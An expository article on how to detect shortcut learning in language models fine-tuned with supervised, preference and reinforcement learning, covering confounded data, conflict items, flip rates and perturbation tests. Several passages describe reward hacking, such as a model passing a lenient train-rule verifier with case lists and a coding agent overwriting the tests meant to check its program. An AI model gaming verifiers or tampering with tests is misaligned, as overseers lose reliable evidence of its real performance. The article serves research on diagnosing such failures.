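# Detecting Shortcut Learning in Language Models Fine-Tuned by Supervised and Reinforcement Learning

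## What is shortcut learning, and how does fine-tuning cause it?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a task or a way of answering, after a long first phase of learning to predict text. Shortcut learning is one way fine-tuning can go wrong. The model learns a decision rule, called the shortcut, that gives right answers on the training data but differs from the intended rule, which is the one its trainers had in mind. The difference shows only on inputs where the two rules lead to different answers. The surface feature that the shortcut relies on, such as a word, a format or a position, is called the cue.

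The simplest case is a model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic problems in which the correct answer is always option A. The model can score full marks either by solving every problem or by always picking A. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, deliberately built such a data set from 1,266 grade-school word problems, with four options each. The answer key is accurate, but the data is confounded because an option's position perfectly predicts whether it is correct. Many of the models they trained on this data kept choosing A after the researchers shuffled the options.

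To check that a model has learned a task, researchers usually set aside a random portion of the data before training and score the model on it afterwards. This check doesn't detect a shortcut, because a random split copies the confound into the test data. If A is the right answer to every question, a model that always chooses A and a model that solves the problems both score 100%, however many held-out questions there are. Shuffling the options separates the two, because always choosing A then scores only about 25%, while solving the problems works as well as before. A weaker confound is in some ways worse. If the cue points to the right answer in 90% of cases, a model that follows it blindly scores 90% on the held-out set and looks like a decent model that gets the harder questions wrong.

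*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions, a definition that later surveys repeat. The paper gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels, or the object's location, which matched its category throughout the data. It learned location, and nothing in the training pictures marked that as a mistake. Which rule is the intended one depends on the people who set the task, and they have to supply it from outside the data.

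### Earlier work on images and text

Most of the examples in Geirhos and colleagues' paper came from image recognition. One network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

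Language models also learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveyed work on models such as BERT, mostly with fewer than a billion parameters, that researchers had fine-tuned to label text. One common task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Models tended to answer "contradiction" whenever a word like "never" appeared. They also relied on words the two sentences shared, a habit the survey traces to how paid workers wrote the examples. When asked for a sentence that follows from another, workers often just deleted a few words. In data sets where the answer was always in the same sentence of the passage, models used position as a cue. BERT's accuracy fell by more than 20% on test data from a different distribution.

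Some of a model's biases exist before fine-tuning. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, separates the shortcuts those examples teach from biases the model already has, such as a preference for options at certain positions. A bias towards option A after fine-tuning therefore proves little about the training unless someone also measured that bias in the base model, meaning the model before that fine-tuning.

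### What each training method optimises

BERT-style models chose from a fixed set of labels, whereas current models write whole answers. Trainers shape those answers with several methods, and each can teach the model to rely on a cue in a different way.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs each prompt with a target answer and adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

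$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y^*$ is its target answer, $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of such pairs, and $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the target. No term in the loss represents the reason for the answer. If every target is just the letter A, the loss reaches zero once the model puts all its probability on A, whatever the question. Targets that include written-out working constrain the model more, because the loss also covers the working, but the model can still predict the final letter without using that working.

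Preference training uses examples of better and worse answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers, each labeled good or bad. With either method, the model can learn any feature that reliably distinguishes the good answers from the bad ones. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) deliberately added such features to training data. In one of their examples, 90% of the preferred answers to questions about a passage contain an irrelevant date, such as 1947, and the rejected answers contain none. In a mathematics dataset, they kept the correct results between 1 and 5, so one problem about baseball cards ends with an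 instruction to divide the result by 20. This shortcut is weaker because knowing the range does not identify the correct answer.

They also ran SFT under the same conditions. In SFT, the date is part of the text the model is trained to imitate. The model sees no bad answers without dates for comparison, so the SFT loss doesn't single out the date as what makes an answer good. The model may well learn different things from the same planted cue under the two methods.

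Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without target answers. The model writes its own, and an automatic check called the verifier decides which of them earn reward, for example by comparing the final number with the known result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the technique, describes this as checking the destination and skipping the path. A widely used algorithm for such training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in the paper *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers, the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and answer $i$ receives the group-relative advantage

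$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. An answer that beats the group's average gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more probable. Answers below the average become less probable.

Suppose a model samples eight answers to one question from the always-A set, and each answer gets reward 1 for a correct letter and 0 otherwise. If two answers end in A, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so those two each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six each get about −0.58. Both correct answers get +1.73 even if one contains flawless arithmetic and the other is a guess. If seven of the eight end in A later in training, the remaining answer gets about −2.65, so training pushes against it much more strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)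 describes how dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. Once all eight answers end in A, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The version in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) From then on, the reward does not favor doing the arithmetic over choosing A out of habit.

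### Why training settles on the easier rule

When the correct answer is always A, the rule "choose A" earns more reward than trying to solve the problems, unless the model never makes a mistake. A model that solves 70% of the problems and picks wrong letters on the rest earns an average reward of 0.70, while "choose A" earns 1.00. The same arithmetic suggests that a cue should lose its influence when it points to the correct answer less often than the model finds that answer without it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents trained with reinforcement learning, which learned to associate superficial words in the prompt with the choice of a tool. The effect grew with the strength of the correlation and largely disappeared below about 80%. The experiments used synthetic data, and the 80% threshold probably isn't universal.

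The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models, which should have less to gain from shortcuts, are less prone to them. Some larger models in Mishra and colleagues' experiment resisted the position cue, but in *Spurious Tool Use* agents seemed to become more susceptible to a cue for a tool as they got better at using that tool.

Ease of learning also matters. Geirhos and colleagues noted that common training procedures favour simple functions, and that the usual classification loss does little to make a network keep learning once it has one good predictor. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) extends this idea with a theorem about outcome rewards, which score only the final answer. It shows that these rewards bias a model towards low-complexity shortcuts whenever the training distribution lets the shortcut stand in for the real causal process. More data of the same kind may not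 help, because the bound depends on how much of the task's variety the data cover, not on the number of examples. The theorem assumes that gradient descent favours simple solutions, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern in safety training, where a model learns to refuse harmful requests. They tracked a reinforcement learning run step by step. In the first 40 steps, reward rose quickly and the model's safe behaviour came to depend on the chat template, the fixed formatting around a user's message. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence shrank but refusals of harmless requests kept rising, which they interpret as the model shifting its reliance to sensitive words such as "exploit". After step 100, reward was near its maximum and the training signal faded, much as it does in the group of eight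 identical letters. The curves are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, and the supporting theory concerns a simplified stand-in for the model.

### Two sources of shortcuts

In the always-A case, the verifier correctly accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The shortcut comes from confounded data, so a more careful verifier of final letters would not prevent it. The other source of shortcuts is a verifier that accepts wrong solutions. *What Broke & Why* recommends verifiable rewards partly because they come from a program rather than a neural network that a model might fool, but programs can also accept wrong solutions.

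*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The model reads a description of some eastbound and westbound trains and must state a rule that sorts them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A verifier that checks only whether the answer labels these particular trains correctly will also accept a list that states no general rule, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". To find out whether the verifier was responsible, the researchers trained two copies of one base model in the same way, but with different verifiers. The copy trained with the lenient verifier increasingly produced answers that passed the check without stating a general rule. With a stricter verifier, which renamed the trains before checking the rule, the share of such answers stayed near zero.

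In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up both sources of shortcuts under GRPO. For the data fault, they made each mathematics problem's index number equal to its answer. For the verifier fault, they left the problems unchanged and let the verifier accept any answer divisible by 5. Researchers can diagnose the data fault by removing the hint from the input and checking whether the model still gets the answer, and the verifier fault by regrading the original answer with an accurate verifier. The repairs also differ, since shuffling answer options does not fix a lenient verifier.

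Guo, Ge and colleagues, in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, warn that a model can earn the reward on multiple-choice questions by guessing or by eliminating weak options. The verifier is right about the letter, but it has accepted a solution that the trainers would not. Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues built some of their SFT targets by sampling 16 answers per prompt from another model and keeping those that passed a correctness check. Any flawed answers that such a check missed would end up among the targets.

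### Memorisation, lost ability, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

A held-out test exposes a model that has memorised its training questions, because the model fails on new questions of the same kind, but a model that has learned a shortcut can pass. The two are easily confused, as Lin and colleagues showed with a card game in which players combine four numbers to reach 24. During training, the jack, queen and king always counted as 10. When the prompt changed their value to 5, the success rate of SFT models mostly fell to near zero, a pattern that earlier work had attributed to memorisation. Lin and colleagues then kept the new instruction in the prompt but scored the answers by the old values, and a fine-tuned Llama model succeeded about as often as it had on the original game. The model could still play new hands, but it had stopped reading the card values from the prompt because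 they never varied in training.

Lost ability is harder to rule out. A model that does badly on shuffled options may have lost the ability to do the arithmetic, or it may do the arithmetic and choose A anyway. Mishra and colleagues found models that worked out the right number in writing and then chose the wrong letter. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their shortcut-taking model had lost its reasoning ability, because it failed when they removed the hint or made it misleading. That inference seems too quick, because a model that can still reason but no longer does so on these prompts would also be expected to fail without the hint. A model can both lose ability and take shortcuts, and a falling score doesn't show which has happened.

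Writers use "reward hacking" loosely. In the narrower sense, it means earning reward through a flaw in the reward itself. This covers the list of trains but not the always-A case, where the reward is correct on every example. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless use the term in their title, and Zhang and colleagues also apply it to faults in the training data, while treating shortcut reasoning as the wider category. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates flaws in the reward from faults in the training data. Some reward hacking still involves no surface cue in the input, as when a coding agent tampers with the evaluation by overwriting the tests meant to check its program.

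Goal misgeneralisation is the the concept closest to the always-A case. The standard example is a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level, so it had kept its ability but pursued the wrong goal. Mishra and colleagues present always-A as a language-model version, in which the answer's position corresponds to the end of the level. The comparison fits best where the model can still solve the problems. If a text classifier answers "contradiction" whenever "never" appears, attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the description of the shortcut.

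## How can a changed input show which rule a model learned?

To distinguish a model that always chooses A from one that solves the problems, a tester needs a conflict item, which is an input on which the two rules give different answers. Moving the correct option from A to C creates a conflict item, because the shortcut still gives A while the intended rule now gives C. Changing the apples in a word problem to pears does not create one, because both rules still give A. A model that always chooses A could therefore pass any number of such edits.

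The tester therefore has to suspect a particular cue before choosing an edit, and the result can count only against rules that predict a different answer from the intended rule on the edited input. For example, if a model picks the same answer text however the tester orders the options, that rules out "choose A", but the model may still be picking the longest option, since reordering doesn't change which option is longest.

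The edit should also change nothing except the cue. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, require the new text to carry the chosen value of the cue and keep all the content that bears on the correct answer. In their example, a model predicts people's occupations from short biographies, and the cue is gender. A good edit changes the names and pronouns and leaves the job duties alone. A program can reorder options exactly, but rewriting prose usually takes a second language model, whose edited text may be longer or less fluent than the original. If the model under test reacts to these differences, it will look as if it reacted to the cue.

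### When the answer should stay and when it should change

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted two kinds of test from software engineering. In an invariance test, the edit doesn't change the correct answer, so the prediction should stay the same. For example, replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. In a directional expectation test, the tester knows how the answer should change. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The tester can also expect a specific label. If two questions about the population of England are duplicates, changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them should change the prediction to "not duplicates".

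Both tests are easy to run on unlabelled text because the tester compares two of the model's predictions with each other. However, a model that calls every tweet positive passes every invariance test. It also passes the "You are lame." test, which a model fails only if its prediction changes in the wrong direction. Tests that require a specific new answer are harder to pass by accident.

One edit can serve both purposes. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, swapped the two sentences in the inference task, where a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. Contradictory sentences still contradict each other after the swap, but entailment usually holds in only one direction. For example, "a dog is running" entails "an animal is running", but not the reverse. If the tester keeps the old labels, a model that reads both sentences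 should therefore keep its score on contradictions and lose most of its score on entailments. One of their six models scored 85.4% on entailment pairs before the swap and 86.0% after it. This suggests that the model ignores the direction of the inference, although an ordinary robustness test would count such a stable score as a success.

Wang and colleagues also expected neutral pairs to keep their label after the swap, though they acknowledged that some do not. For example, "An animal is running" followed by "A dog is running" is neutral, because the animal may not be a dog, but swapping the sentences produces an entailment. A model that correctly labels the swapped pair as entailment is marked wrong. Researchers should check a sample of edited items by hand before treating errors on them as evidence of a shortcut.

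### What to count

Conflict items are those where the cue points to a wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of these items that the model answers correctly, and the cue-following rate is the share on which it gives the cue's answer. With two classes, the two figures add up to 100% if the model always names one of the classes. With four options, they can add up to less. A model might answer 30% of conflict items correctly, follow the cue on 50%, and make ordinary mistakes on the remaining 20% by choosing a different wrong option.

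Paired accuracy uses two versions of each item and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always chooses A fails every pair in which the correct option moves away from A. Random guessing between two classes succeeds on 25% of pairs, compared with 50% of single items.

The flip rate is the share of items on which the model's answer changes after the edit. For reordered options, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) defines a flip by the content of the chosen option, not its letter. The model answers each question once per rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), and the question counts as a flip if the chosen content ever changes. A model that always answers A therefore flips on every question, because A holds a different option in each rotation.

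Definitions of a flip vary, however. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) counts one only when a system is right under some orderings and wrong under others, so a switch from one wrong option to another does not count. Comparing only two orderings can miss changes that a full set of rotations would catch, so the two-order rate is never higher. Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition and the same number of orderings. In an expected-change test, a flip to the right answer is instead the result the tester hopes to see.

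A low flip rate does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can keep choosing the same wrong option. The table gives the expected results for four imaginary models on four-option questions, each asked under all four rotations. These results hold if an option's length is unrelated to whether it is correct.

| What the model does | Accuracy | Flip rate | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|---|---|
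| Solves every question | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Always chooses A | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses afresh each time | 25% | 98% | 25% |
| Always chooses the longest option | 25% | 0% | 25% |

Three of these models have the same accuracy for different reasons. The flip rate identifies the model that relies on length, and only the share of A answers distinguishes a model that uses the position rule from one that guesses.

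### Separating cue-following from ability

Many experiments report the difference in accuracy between items where the cue agrees with the right answer and items where it conflicts. For instance, in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" more often into reviews with higher ratings, then built an "anti-test set" with the pattern reversed. Under a simple model of behaviour, this kind of difference can be interpreted directly.

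Take a two-class task. Suppose the cue decides a share $s$ of the items, and the model solves the rest with accuracy $a$. Where the cue and the intended rule agree, all the items that the cue decides come out right:

$$A_{\text{agree}} = s + (1-s)\,a$$

Where they conflict, all of those items come out wrong:

$$A_{\text{conflict}} = (1-s)\,a$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $s$, and dividing $A_{\text{conflict}}$ by $1-s$ gives $a$. If a model scores 0.92 on agreeing items and 0.32 on conflict items, then $s = 0.92 - 0.32 = 0.60$ and $a = 0.32/0.40 = 0.80$. According to the formula, the model gets four out of five items right when the cue does not decide the answer, even though the score of 0.32 alone suggests it can hardly do the task.

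Psychologists have long used the same algebra. Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure uses it to separate automatic from deliberate influences on behaviour. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and the habit of reading the word acts as the cue. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, reviews this work and says the procedure opened up a great deal of research, but notes that it needed strong assumptions, such as independence of the two processes, which remain controversial. *ACC Neuro-over-Connectivity Is Associated with Mathematically Modeled Additional Encoding Operations of Schizophrenia* questions whether the measurement model is valid at all and advises against using it.

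Some of the assumptions are easy to meet in tests of language models. For example, agreeing and conflicting items must be equally hard, which the tester can ensure by using two versions of the same items. The model must also rely on the cue as often on conflicting items as on agreeing ones. This assumption could fail for a model that writes out its working, if it sometimes changes its answer when its result doesn't match option A.

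Independence matters more for $a$ than for $s$. Suppose the cue decides the answer mostly on hard questions. The difference between the two scores still gives $s$, the share of items that the cue decides, but the remaining 40% are mostly easy. The estimate $a = 0.80$ is then accurate for those items but overstates how well the model could do on the whole set.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the cue either decides an item completely or has no effect on it. Matton and colleagues derive a different picture, in which the cue shifts the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one class divided by that of the other:

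$$\operatorname{logit} p(x, c) = \operatorname{logit} p^*(x) + \lambda(c), \qquad \lambda(c) = \log\frac{P(c \mid Y=1)}{P(c \mid Y=0)}$$

Here $p^*(x)$ is the probability of class 1 given only the relevant content of the text $x$, and $p(x,c)$ is the model's probability of class 1 when the cue has value $c$. The term $\lambda(c)$ depends on how often that value appears with each class $Y$ in training. The derivation assumes that the model has matched its training data and that, within each class, the cue is unrelated to the rest of the text.

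Suppose a word appears in 90% of class-0 training texts and 10% of class-1 texts. Its presence shifts the log-odds of class 1 by $\log(0.1/0.9)$, or about −2.2. If the content alone makes class 1 90% likely, adding the word lowers the probability to 50%. If the content makes class 1 only 60% likely, the probability falls to about 14% and the model wrongly predicts class 0. The word therefore changes the prediction only when the content evidence is weak enough. An estimate of $s = 0.60$ would then mean that 60% of the test items had such weak evidence, and the same model would have a lower $s$ on an easier test set.

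Ok and colleagues found this kind of pattern when the order of the options changed. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, flips concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. They leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips, and most of their results come from ordinary models rather than models trained on a planted cue. A perfect confound such as always-A would make $\lambda$ infinite, so the model would follow the cue however clear the content is. Matton and colleagues exclude that case by assumption.

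The formula sometimes gives implausible values when its assumptions fail. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model to judge whether two numbers add up to at least 10, with a shortcut that asks only whether the first number is at least 5. After plain fine-tuning, the model scored 77.6% where the shortcut agreed with the right answer and 3.2% where it didn't, which gives $s = 0.74$ and $a = 0.125$. An accuracy of 12.5% makes no sense for items the model is supposedly solving, because guessing on a yes-or-no question would give 50%. Using only the shortcut doesn't explain the scores either, because it would give 100% on the agreeing items. The model may have learned a third rule. The two halves of the test set may also have differed in difficulty, because they contained different number pairs rather than two versions of the same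 ones.

### Scores below chance and scores at chance

On two-class conflict items, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average. A model that scores 20% on a reasonable number of items is not guessing, because reversing its answers would give 80%. The cue is probably leading it to the wrong class, though a mistake in the answer key for the edited items would produce the same score.

A score of 50% is harder to interpret. The model may have lost the ability to do the task and be guessing. Or it may be following the cue on 37.5% of the items and solving the rest with 80% accuracy, which gives $0.625 \times 0.80 = 0.50$. Accuracy on the agreeing items distinguishes these explanations, since a guessing model scores 50% there too, while the cue-following model scores 87.5%.

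With several options, overall accuracy on shuffled questions can't distinguish a model that always chooses A from one that guesses, since both score at chance. Overall accuracy can also hide a partial shortcut. Suppose the cue again decides 60% of the questions and the model solves 80% of the rest. The model scores 92% when the correct option is at A and 32% when it is at B, C or D. Its average is 47%, which a mediocre solver with no particular bias could also score.

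Splitting the accuracy by the position of the correct option exposes the pattern. Ok and colleagues show that, if every option appears once at every position, the accuracy with the correct option at letter $j$ is

$$A_j = SC + FL \cdot h_j$$

where $SC$ is the share of questions the model gets right under every rotation, $FL$ is the flip rate, and $h_j$ is the accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct option is at $j$. In the example, if the model repeats its other mistakes under every rotation, $SC$ is 0.32 and $FL$ is 0.60, while $h$ is 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. This formula is plain bookkeeping. It holds whatever made the model flip, and so it can't identify the cause.

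When no answer key is available, the tester can count how often the model chooses each letter. The unevenness of the answers is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Ok and colleagues prove that the unevenness across all questions equals the flip rate times the unevenness among only the questions that flip, which they call the positional skew. A model that flips on 80% of questions with a mild lean towards A can therefore have the same overall unevenness as one that flips on 20% with a strong lean. A single bias score can't distinguish these two cases, which probably need different explanations.

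The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. Some papers report pass@16, which counts a question as correct if any of 16 sampled answers is right. On four-option questions, random guessing meets that standard about 99% of the time, since $1 - 0.75^{16} \approx 0.99$. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) corrects for this when it estimates how many of a model's errors further training could fix. Without such a correction, a model that picks letters at random would appear able to answer nearly every question.

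### Which controls are needed?

The first control is the base model, which may already favour A. If the base model chooses A on 40% of shuffled questions and the fine-tuned model does so on 55%, fine-tuning added only 15 percentage points.

To find out which part of the training had the effect, the tester needs a matched control in addition to the base model. The control is trained on the same questions for the same number of steps, but with the correct answers spread evenly over the positions. If the accuracy of the model trained on confounded data drops by 60 points from agreeing to conflict items, and that of the matched control drops by 5, about 55 points of the drop are due to the confound. Without this control, the tester may mistake a general effect of fine-tuning, such as weaker arithmetic or a new answer format, for an effect of the cue.

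*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers. In one case where sampled accuracy improved, the share of answers that stated their result on an explicit line also rose, from 77% to between 82% and 85%. A format-only control improved accuracy even more, so the experiment could not separate that gain from the effect of better formatting.

A third control is an edit about the same size as the cue edit that leaves the cue and the correct answer unchanged. This control is useful because some models change their answers after almost any edit. Ribeiro and colleagues added random links and user handles to tweets, which should not affect sentiment, and one commercial system changed its prediction in 24.8% of cases. If an edit to the cue flips 30% of a model's answers and a harmless edit of the same length flips 25%, the cue explains very few of the flips.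 If the model samples its answers at random, some will change with no edit at all, and running the unedited prompt twice helps show how often this happens.

Finally, the experimenter should train several copies of the model with different random seeds, which usually set the order of the examples and other random parts of training. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a training recipe that lowered a vision-language model's accuracy by 2.9 to 5.9 points, depending on the seed. If two training methods are run only once each, a three-point difference between them could easily come from the seed.

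### What can 100 to 200 items establish?

Hand-checked conflict items take time to make, so test sets are often small. For a strong shortcut, that is not a serious problem. A score of 32% on 100 two-class conflict items has a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 41%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If 200 items, each in two versions, give the scores of 0.92 and 0.32 from the worked example, the interval for $s$ runs from about 0.53 to 0.67. The interval for $a$ is wider, from about 0.71 to 0.89, because only the 80 items that the cue does not decide carry information about it. (Both figures assume that the model answers those 80 items the same way in both versions.)

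A paired test can detect small effects that a comparison of separate samples would miss, because it compares the results for each question with and without the edit. Suppose an edit to 200 questions lowers accuracy from 80% to 73%, with 22 questions going from right to wrong, 8 going from wrong to right, and 170 not changing. If the tester treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −1 to 15 points, which includes zero. McNemar's test, which is paired, uses only the 30 questions whose result changed. If the edit had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur with a probability of about 0.016.

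With $b$ changes from right to wrong, $c$ from wrong to right and $n$ questions in total, an approximate 95% interval for the drop is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

The interval for this example is 1.7 to 12.3 points. The edit probably does some harm, but the data don't show whether the harm is trivial or serious. With 100 questions and the same proportions (11 changes one way and 4 the other), the probability rises to about 0.12 and the interval includes zero.

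Even if no answer flips on 100 independent items, the true flip rate could be as high as 3%, or about 1.5% with 200 items. Comparing two trained models is harder. If one has an estimated $s$ of 0.60 and the other 0.55, each from its own set of 200 items, the uncertainty on the difference is about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank them. *Is it RL or Data?* reports a similar case, in which GRPO training on two different prompt sets gave accuracies one point apart on 300 test problems, with an interval for the difference from −3.7 to +1.7 points.

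These calculations treat the items as independent. Two hundred questions generated from ten templates give much less information than 200 independent questions, because a model that has trouble with one template will tend to fail all twenty of its variants. A bootstrap can account for this if the tester resamples whole templates. The tester builds a new test set by drawing templates at random from the old one, with replacement and with all their questions, then recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the result varies.

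None of these intervals covers the variation between training runs. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* runs a paired bootstrap over questions for each seed and separately reports the range across seeds. Adding test questions reduces the uncertainty about one trained model, but checking whether the method reliably produces the same shortcut requires more training runs.

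## What do adversarial perturbations reveal?

Testers mostly reword an input, insert or remove a suspected cue, corrupt the text, or rename the objects in it. After any of these edits, they need to know what the model should answer. This is harder than it looks for rewording, which is probably the most common edit.

### Rewording

Rewording should preserve meaning. The simplest method replaces words with synonyms, but few synonyms are exact. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speaker who says "My car has four wheels", which implies that the speaker owns a car. If "vehicle" replaces "car", the conclusion no longer follows, because the vehicle could be a quad bike. The model in the example correctly changed its answer to "Unknown", but a test that expected the old answer would have counted this as an error.

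Some testers therefore constrain the rewriting. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), the language model that replaced the words had to keep technical terms and list every substitution, which makes its work easier to check. *LGMT* instead makes the change in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. One law of logic turns "All birds can fly" into "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which is true in the same circumstances. Mistakes can then enter only when the formula is translated back into English.

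However, logically equivalent sentences can differ in difficulty. Most people would find the second sentence about birds harder to follow, and a model that gets it wrong may just be bad at negation. The same doubt applies to *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), which reports that even advanced models lost accuracy when the rules in a reasoning problem were replaced with equivalent ones and the facts stayed the same.

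How often an edit preserves meaning depends partly on the standard used. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) checked only whether the expected answer and the information needed to reach it survived edits such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. The information was intact in 99.8% of the judged cases. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the original and edited texts meant the same. It accepted all layout changes but only 74% of word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. The judge can also be too lenient. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

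Romanou and colleagues measured how the worst edit of each kind affected accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Word-level edits lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points for the same models, and did not lower it for Llama 3.1 8B. These smaller losses do not necessarily show robustness, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

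An edit can also change many answers while leaving average accuracy almost the same. When Tran replaced words in science questions with words that people easily confuse with them, the net change in accuracy was close to zero for every model, but about fifty answers per model changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changes the names in mathematics problems or writes "$5" as "5 dollars", counts only changes from right to wrong as flips.

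A paraphrase changes many surface features at once, so a drop in accuracy shows that the model is sensitive to something in the wording but not which feature is responsible. A paraphrase can also leave the cue in place, as it would if the always-A questions were reworded.

### Inserting or removing a suspected cue

A tester can test a cue by adding it to inputs that lack it or removing it from inputs that have it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chunky Post-Training* with Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. In one of the model's mathematics data sets, 23% of the prompts contained LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In that same set, 65% of the answers used sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it has to make up the output of any such code it writes.

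The researchers inserted LaTeX into problems from a different data set without changing the mathematics. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the outputs it invented were often wrong. Both the cue and the behaviour it would trigger could be inferred beforehand from the published data, so this is much better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing.

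They also reformatted 1,500 logic questions to match the layout of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for answers such as "YES". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, hardly changed on the same questions, so the new layout probably didn't make them harder in general. This comparison is weaker than a matched control because the two models differ in much more than their exposure to those exercises.

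An inserted cue may also carry real information. A layout with headings such as "Context:" could reasonably suggest that the user wants a brief answer, even if the user doesn't ask for one. Removing a cue is riskier when it is a meaningful word, because deleting "never" usually reverses a sentence. Formatting is easier to handle because testers can vary the chat template around a safety prompt without changing the request.

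### Corrupting the text

A corruption test removes information that the intended rule needs, for example by deleting every noun, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, the remaining words must be enough to predict the answer, or the model must have learned the answer elsewhere.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, applied this test to eight large language models and several smaller models fine-tuned for the task. Most of their items come from the inference task, where the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated how much of its above-chance performance each one kept:

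$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores before and after corruption, and $c$ is the chance score. The score of RoBERTa, one of the fine-tuned models, fell from 87.8% to 72.8% on the MNLI data set when the nouns were removed. With three labels, chance is 33.3%, so RoBERTa kept about 72% of its above-chance performance.

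Every system that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), though the researchers tested it on only 400 items per task.

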